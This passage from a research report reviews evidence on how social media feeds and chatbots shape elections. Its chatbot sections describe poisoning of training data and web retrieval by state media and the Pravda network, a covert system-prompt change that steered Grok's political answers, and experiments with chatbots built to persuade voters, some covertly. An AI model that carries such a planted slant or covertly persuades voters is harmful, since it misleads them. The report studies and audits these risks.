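| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7 of 13 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 9 of 72 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 8 of 89 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | 9 of 71 |

Politicians wrote a minority of the posts in the feed. Musk's account appeared most often, though the artificial accounts did not follow it. The American far-right broadcaster Alex Jones came second, and two AfD politicians came third and fourth.

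Relative to how much it posted, the BSW appeared in feeds even more often than the AfD, which Musk's campaign for the AfD does not explain. Part of the reason may be that the study's artificial accounts followed more than half of the BSW accounts it covered but only about an eighth of the AfD's and the SPD's, and feeds show followed accounts more often. This cannot explain the gap between the AfD and the SPD, because the artificial accounts followed almost the same share of each party's accounts.

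Popularity explains some of that gap, since AfD posts drew more likes and reposts on average. Prama and colleagues estimated how often each post would appear based on its views, likes and other reactions, and whether the test accounts followed its author. AfD posts still appeared 1.09 times more per post than predicted. The figure was 3.97 for the BSW and 1.30 for the CSU, the CDU's mainstream Bavarian sister party. These results don't fit a boost reserved for the AfD or a general preference for extremes. The model explained only 7% of the variation in appearances, compared with 6% without party labels. It did not account for the posts' content, so a preference for posts about migration, for example, could look like a preference for a party.

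Musk's open campaigning could have produced much of the skew by itself. AfD posts drew about twice as much engagement in January as they had between mid-November and mid-December. If Musk's endorsement sent his followers to like Weidel's posts, the existing ranking system would have shown those posts to more people in response. The German feed would then have tilted towards the side its foreign owner supported, even if he had not changed the ranking system.

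### TikTok before the German and American elections

The main study of TikTok in the same German campaign, *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues, 2025), compared engagement with videos rather than auditing feeds. The researchers used language models to classify 25,292 videos that 727 accounts of politicians and parties had posted in the months before the vote. Videos that expressed hostility towards another group got 37% more views and 79% more comments, after the researchers accounted for other features of the video and its author's party. Such hostility appeared in 78% of AfD videos and 61% of those from Die Linke, on the far left, against an average of 49%.

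On TikTok, AfD videos got 128% more views than similar videos from the SPD, and Die Linke's got 125% more. Like other engagement figures, these cannot separate the effect of TikTok's ranking from users' own preference for combative content. They are some evidence against simple favouritism, because a platform secretly helping one end of the political spectrum would be unlikely to help the other end almost equally.

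In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues audited TikTok's feed. TikTok was then a foreign platform for American voters. Each week from 30 April 2024, the researchers created 21 accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers excluded some runs because of bans, outages and unequal viewing, which left 323 week-long runs. Three language models classified the recommended videos by majority vote.

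Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Both differences appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, shares, comments and followers. Most of the skew came from videos attacking the other party.

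This test is much larger than the German audit of X, and its result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the classification relied on transcripts, which existed for only 23% of the unique videos recommended, although the researchers found no significant partisan difference between these and a sample of the rest. The test also does not rule out an innocent explanation. Democratic channels often criticised Trump, and "Trump" hashtags were among their most common, so a system that had learned only that an account watches videos about him might well recommend some by his supporters.

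### Why audits rarely find the cause

If an audit finds a surplus of one party's posts, someone at the company may have boosted them, the ranking model may have learned that many users react to them, or fake accounts may have distorted what the model learned. The feed would look the same in each case.

A sudden change on a known date can narrow down the possible causes. Graham and Andrejevic, cited by Prama and colleagues, reported that X's ranking changed in July 2024 in a way that promoted Musk's posts. But Musk endorsed Donald Trump that month, so his audience might have grown without a ranking change. Internal records could settle the question. Unlike academics, the European Commission has powers to demand those records, and it has opened an inquiry into X's ranking.

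Artificial accounts are also poor imitations of people. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that TikTok usually recognised a test account's interest in gaming or food within the first 200 videos it showed the account. Gaming videos then made up about two-thirds of what the gaming accounts saw. But these accounts rewatched and liked every matching video and followed its creator, which few people do. An artificial account also has no political opinions that a feed could change, which is why Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) experimented on real X users.

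In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. The work took about nine person-months, and they had to rewrite the software because the site had changed. Some of the old results no longer held. One original study had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but more than three years later, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect.

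Some of this difference may come from the tests rather than from TikTok. The team requested TikTok's data on the artificial accounts and found that the platform may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some tests. The "follow" button on the website did not seem to work even for real users. A different measure of personalisation, or slightly different interests for the accounts, could also reverse a finding.

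Politics can make results go out of date even faster. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran tests in September 2025 and January 2026, with 20 of their 68 accounts set to watch videos about American politics (*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, 2026). Those accounts' feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos, the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues had found in 2024. The methods differed, so this does not refute the earlier result. TikTok may have changed its ranking, or people may have posted more videos against a Republican government than they had against a Democratic one.

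Repeating the same test for years would help distinguish these explanations, but platforms can make that difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November, six days after the election, and the data collection ended.

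## What experiments show about feeds and political opinions

To measure whether ranking affects what people think, researchers have to give real users different feeds at random and question them afterwards. The main experiments of this kind studied Americans using American platforms.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American users of X to keep to one feed for about seven weeks, either the algorithmic For You feed or a chronological feed that showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and published the results in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

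Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had already been using For You and 24% the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, two that kept their old feed and two that switched.

| Final survey answer | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched to algorithmic (580) | Stayed algorithmic (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
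| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Holds a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump differed by 5.5 points and views of Zelensky by 7.4. All three estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 1.8 to 13.0 for views of Zelensky.

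With this many questions, a few differences could appear by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. These are intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they complied. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

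The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may move faster than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to shift. Those whose opinions moved seem to have been mostly Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that is right, the feed pushed people who were already open to conservative arguments further in that direction and had little effect on Democrats.

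Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison included about three times as many people as the other one, so it is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while political activists' share was 21.5% in the chronological feeds and 27.3% in the algorithmic ones. The share of conservative posts was 2.5 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feeds, and the share of liberal posts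 was one point higher.

People who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to end up following a conservative account. There was no such increase for liberal accounts or news outlets. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore still have seen much of what it had introduced them to.

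The table also shows that, after seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along (40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky). This fits the explanation that the algorithm had moved the long-time users earlier and the effect had lasted. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so their opinions may have differed for other reasons.

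The main weakness is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing people who had already chosen different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. The researchers also developed their explanation after seeing the result. Philine Widmer, one of the team, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that they had not expected the effects to be so one-directional. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some weeks, switch it off, and see whether the same people's opinions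 went back.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

The best-known evidence against political effects comes from a project that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil content fell by 43%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). People spent much less time on both platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, affective polarisation or how far apart people were on the issues.

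Two related experiments on Facebook also found no change in political attitudes. One removed all reshared posts, which cut the proportion of political news in people's feeds by more than half. The other, reported by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The researchers measured eight attitudes, including opinions of the candidates, and none changed.

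These results are consistent with the asymmetry on X. The Meta experiments all took something away from people who were already used to the ranked feed, and removing the algorithm on X had no effect either. Ranking might have influenced Facebook's users years earlier, so the Meta results don't show that it never did.

They don't show that it did, however, and the results might differ for at least two other reasons. Political content made up about 13.5% of feeds on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram, compared with roughly half of the posts recorded on X, so Meta's algorithms had less political material to rank. The two projects also emphasised different outcomes. Both measured affective polarisation, but even switching on the algorithm on X did not change it, so the asymmetry isn't needed to explain why Meta's researchers found no effect on it. The asymmetry matters more for opinions on current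 issues, which seem easier to change.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues questioned the Meta experiment's comparison because Facebook had temporarily adopted stricter news ranking around the election. According to University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works, the stricter ranking cut views of misinformation by at least 24% and substantially overlapped with the experiment. People who kept the ranked feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which could have hidden a benefit of switching to the chronological feed.

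Meta's involvement was another concern. The company could not block the findings, but Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner still considered the studies rigorous, and I see no reason to discard them.

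### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in X's For You feed. This was the only change to the feed, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

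The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. It intercepted posts before they appeared, and a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days and then intervened for seven.

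For one set of participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw about 91% fewer of them. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. For another set, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, and their feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees. Both confidence intervals only narrowly exclude zero, but the two results support each other because the effects were in opposite directions, as expected.

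So removing content from a feed can change attitudes. The extension may have had this effect because it also demoted hostile posts from accounts the participants followed, which a chronological feed leaves in place. That would fit Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. The Facebook experiment with like-minded sources also demoted posts from friends and followed pages, and it had no effect. But it demoted everything those sources posted, and only a small fraction of that was about politics.

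A larger experiment suggests that such effects are real but small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking added news from credible outlets, and another favoured posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news. The browser extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. Changing every feed might have a larger effect.

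Piccardi and colleagues' test of adding hostile posts is the most relevant to owner steering, since a company could make a similar change to the feeds of voters abroad. Those voters might not notice, as 74% of the participants reported no effect on their experience of X. But the researchers measured attitudes only once after the experiment, the day after it ended, so the change in attitudes may not have lasted.

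### Applying the results to elections abroad

Applying the 2023 result to a German election, for example, requires assuming that X's ranking still has the same effect, that it favours the same side in Germany, and that Germans respond as Americans did. The first assumption is doubtful because X has replaced its ranking code since the experiment. Even the effect on engagement may not be stable. Gauthier and colleagues found the algorithmic feed more engaging, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months studied. The Meta experiments are also dated. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram's feed became far more algorithmic in 2021, after the experiment had ended.

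The political direction could also differ by country. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X's algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be content that was more conservative. In the German audit, the test feeds over-represented both the AfD and the left-wing BSW.

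The effects on opinion also come from an unusual group, the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. Most users already have the algorithm switched on, and the experiment does not show how far their opinions would move if X's owner adjusted it. The result is not evidence of steering by X's owner or of foreign interference. People who switched the algorithm on became more sympathetic to the Kremlin's position on Ukraine, but the researchers did not investigate whether Russia was behind any of the posts those people saw. The experiment also measured opinions, not votes.

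These experiments could, however, underestimate the influence of ranking. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians and activists keep posting as before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) points out that ranking can also affect users indirectly by changing what people choose to post. If a ranking system rewards hostility, for example, candidates may write more hostile posts, which voters would see whichever feed they use.

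Evidence from elections outside the United States is thin. During France's 2022 presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, had people deactivate Facebook and found that they became happier but knew less about politics. Deactivation removes friends, groups and news along with the ranking, so the study does not show what the ranking did. Gauthier and colleagues' design would be easier to repeat abroad than Meta's because it used a setting available to every X user and paid participants at most $10 each.

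## How a chatbot's political answers are shaped from abroad

People outside the voter's country can influence a chatbot's political answers at five points.

| Point of control | Who controls it | Could an outsider see a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text a model learns from | The developer selects it, but publishers and governments everywhere produce it | Rarely, because most companies keep their data secret |
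| Fine-tuning: further training towards the answers a developer wants | The developer, or anyone at all if the model is open-weight | Through its effect on answers, or by examining the weights if they are public |
| System prompt | The company that operates the chatbot | Yes, if the company publishes it; otherwise only through repeated testing |
| Web retrieval: pages the chatbot finds before it answers | The operator picks the search tool, but anyone can publish a page | Partly, since chatbots often cite their sources |
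| Output filters: software that blocks a finished answer | The operator | Sometimes, when an error message replaces the answer |

The developer and the operator are usually the same company in the home country, but Amazon, for example, offers its customers a copy of a model developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The five points also differ in how quickly they can be changed. Training a new model takes months, while an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and change the answers in every country at once.

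### State media in the training data

American developers train their models on text from across the web, including text written by governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages that matched Chinese state media. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but almost 24% of those mentioning some political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

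*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, examines whether Chinese state media affects chatbots' answers. Companies do not disclose their commercial training data, so the researchers looked for signs of state media in it by giving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words of phrases typical of that media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the language alone does not explain the result. But the researchers acknowledge that models tend to be influenced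 most by what they saw last, and the same articles might matter less in a normal training run.

Commercial models show the pattern this would produce. When research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audits on 2026 models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

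For most of these countries, the influence starts domestically. A government that controls its own press may tilt an American chatbot's answers in its favour, and its own voters then get those answers from a source that looks independent. The influence becomes foreign when people in another country use the same language. Training Llama 2 on text in mainland China's simplified characters also shifted its answers in the traditional characters that Taiwanese voters use. The researchers have no evidence that any government intended these effects.

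### How Chinese models answer political questions

The Chinese state also regulates the models directly. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that endangers national unity. They must register with the internet regulator before launch, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

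In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models were at least as accurate as the American ones. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

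Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the refusals without any deliberate restriction. If it did, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that regulation matters, although the study cannot prove it.

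Later tests found larger differences between languages. The US standards agency NIST found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A voter in Madrid might therefore notice nothing unusual in a model whose Chinese answers clearly follow the party line. This does not hold for every model. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

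Researchers disagree about how much of this remains when the model runs outside China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of other, mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon did not. Some of the restrictions are in filters that a foreign host can leave out. During tests for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's own service sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

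However, filters are only part of the explanation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to models trained on its outputs, a process called distillation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern inside the weights of both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that it links to alignment with the Chinese government. Outsiders can search for such patterns only because the weights are public, which also lets them edit the weights. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have removed much of R1's censorship without training a new model. Distillation can also remove censorship, though, as well as pass it on. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied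 there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the camps.

Almost all these questions concern China. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, both copies of R1 answered much like the Western models. The evidence therefore gives reason to worry about elections in which China is an issue, above all in Taiwan, but it does not show that Chinese models favour a party in Germany or Brazil.

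### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering X users' questions about baseball, video games and HBO Max with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims, and the South African government strongly denies that a genocide is taking place. These replies had largely stopped by the next day.

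xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at 3:15 that morning, California time. It said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was ‘unauthorized’* (2025). It had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly stopped answering questions about whether Musk and Donald Trump spread disinformation. Nolan (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder blamed that change on a former OpenAI employee.

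Someone at xAI had therefore steered the model's political answers. Whether this was owner steering depends on who approved the change. The answers matched Musk's opinions, which is a reason to suspect him, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change, and xAI never published the altered prompt. The change was unusually easy to notice because it affected unrelated questions. If the instruction had worked only when people asked about South Africa, users might have assumed they were getting Grok's normal answers.

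Publishing a chatbot's system prompt helps only if the published version is complete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing their system prompts, and OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as not doing so.

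### Detecting a hidden change

Outsiders can sometimes detect a new system prompt from the answers alone. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a chatbot the same general questions many times on two dates. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each date, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the dates at random, thousands of times if necessary, and calculates

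p = (shuffles with similarity no higher than the real one) / (all shuffles)

A p-value below 0.05 means the answers have changed more than chance would readily explain. In tests with prompts that introduced religious or political beliefs, the method classified at least 95% of cases correctly. It made no errors in 50 comparisons using Grok 4's long published prompt, although these tested only one altered version of that prompt.

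The test shows that something changed, but not which side the change favours or who made it. Even typing errors in a prompt can trigger a positive result, and so could a routine model update. The test also requires answers collected before the change, so a regulator who starts looking after a scandal may be too late. Finding a lasting slant requires a different comparison, either with other models or with a reference such as a party's stated positions, neither of which is necessarily neutral. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that DeepSeek might have looked less unusual if compared with Chinese models.

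### Grokipedia and its owner's politics

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk presented as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It is easier to study than a chatbot because every reader sees the same text. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 articles, nearly the entire site. More than half carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these closely followed the originals. Articles on controversial topics and elected officials differed more. About 5.5% of all articles cited a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikipedia's parent organisation.)

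The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited a conversation in which an X user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer became a source for an encyclopedia that Grok itself wrote. Another article repeated an accusation Musk made against Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer. These examples show how an owner's concerns can enter articles about foreign politicians, but not how often this happens.

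*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Where Grokipedia's articles differed sharply from Wikipedia's, their most-cited news sources were further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art. The sample came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, which probably over-represent contentious subjects, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) also found more right-leaning content in Grokipedia, but compared only a few articles.

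The best international evidence comes from *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026). The study matched 1,394 members of governments around the world with experts' ratings of their parties, then had Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral rate each politician's Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia biographies as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia ones, and even Grok rated its own encyclopedia as more biased than Wikipedia.

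Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right. It was less favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia was more favourable to them. This pattern resembles Musk's politics, but Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties committed to democratic pluralism, which does not suggest a simple preference for the far right. The researchers did not check the AI ratings against human ones, and the four models that produced them differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated a quarter of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral.

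Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested more directly whether Grokipedia helps the people Musk supports. They used a language model to estimate whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of Democrats' did. This gap no longer looks like a party bias once politicians' voting records are taken into account. On both sites, more conservative members of Congress had more conservative-seeming biographies, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (a slope of 0.437, against 0.210 on Wikipedia). Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies further right and the most liberal politicians' further left.

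The researchers then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison shows no sign that Musk's candidates were favoured, though a sample this small could have missed a slight effect. Grok may simply describe politicians in the language of their supporters. The method also cannot fully distinguish taking a conservative's side from describing conservative positions at greater length.

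Grokipedia's slant can reach people who never visit the site. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count cited by Koch and Posztos. One company's editorial choices can therefore enter the answers of its competitors' chatbots.

### Publishing material for chatbots to find

A foreign campaign can try to influence a chatbot's answers by publishing material online for AI systems to pick up. The Pravda network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels on many websites that few people read. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested that the network was publishing for AI systems and called the practice "LLM grooming". Developers may collect the articles as training data, which would affect models released months later, or a chatbot may find them in a web search within hours. A campaign gains from web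 search only if the search tool ranks its pages above better ones.

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Its staff asked about each story neutrally, then with a question that assumed it was true, and then while posing as a propagandist requesting an article. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's sites. Those links show that chatbots retrieved the network's pages at least some of the time. But two-thirds of the questions invited a false answer, and NewsGuard had picked stories the network was known to promote, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary voter would get a false answer.

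Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much less in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They questioned four chatbots from locations in Manchester and Bern, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attribute these cases mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search finds the propaganda first. This explanation fits NewsGuard's results better than general corruption of the models by the network does. It also suggests that the risk is greatest when a new rumour spreads about a local candidate or in a small language before journalists have had time to check it, as with the accusation against James Talarico.

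### Chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It gave them the political views of fictional voters, asked which party suited each one, and compared the advice with that of the established Dutch voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The centre-right CDA almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched its programme. The authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and called on the providers to stop their products from giving it.

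The result is more likely to have arisen because all four models learned from similar text, in which the best-known party on each side appears most often, than because an owner was helping a political side. The two parties are opponents, and the chatbots came from competing companies in two countries. The effect on the CDA would be the same either way, and a Dutch voter would have had trouble noticing it, since each person sees only their own advice.

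*A Cautionary Tale About Neutrally Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth et al., 2025) examined the political positions of general-purpose models by having them respond to the 38 policy statements in Germany's official voting aid, Wahl-O-Mat. On average, the models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time and with right-wing parties about 30% of the time. Of two AI tools designed specifically to inform voters, one misstated the parties' positions in a quarter of cases and the other in more than half.

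The German result would not have predicted the Dutch one. A model that agrees mostly with the left when asked for its own position can still direct many right-wing voters to the PVV, and a model with no opinions could misreport a party's positions. An audit of voting advice therefore has to start from voters with known views and check whether the model ranks each party first for the voters it suits best.

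## How far chatbots change voters' minds

In most experiments on whether chatbots change voters' minds, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. In November 2026, researchers reported that a chatbot arguing covertly while people used it for other things had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

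### Arguing for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates. The chatbot had instructions to be polite and factual and to respond to the participant's views. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

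The table shows the difference between the two groups afterwards, adjusted for where they started. The Canadian and Polish results are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (95% interval) | Increase in intended votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
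| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures compare people who had talked to opposing chatbots, so a single chatbot would produce only part of the gap. Voters who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

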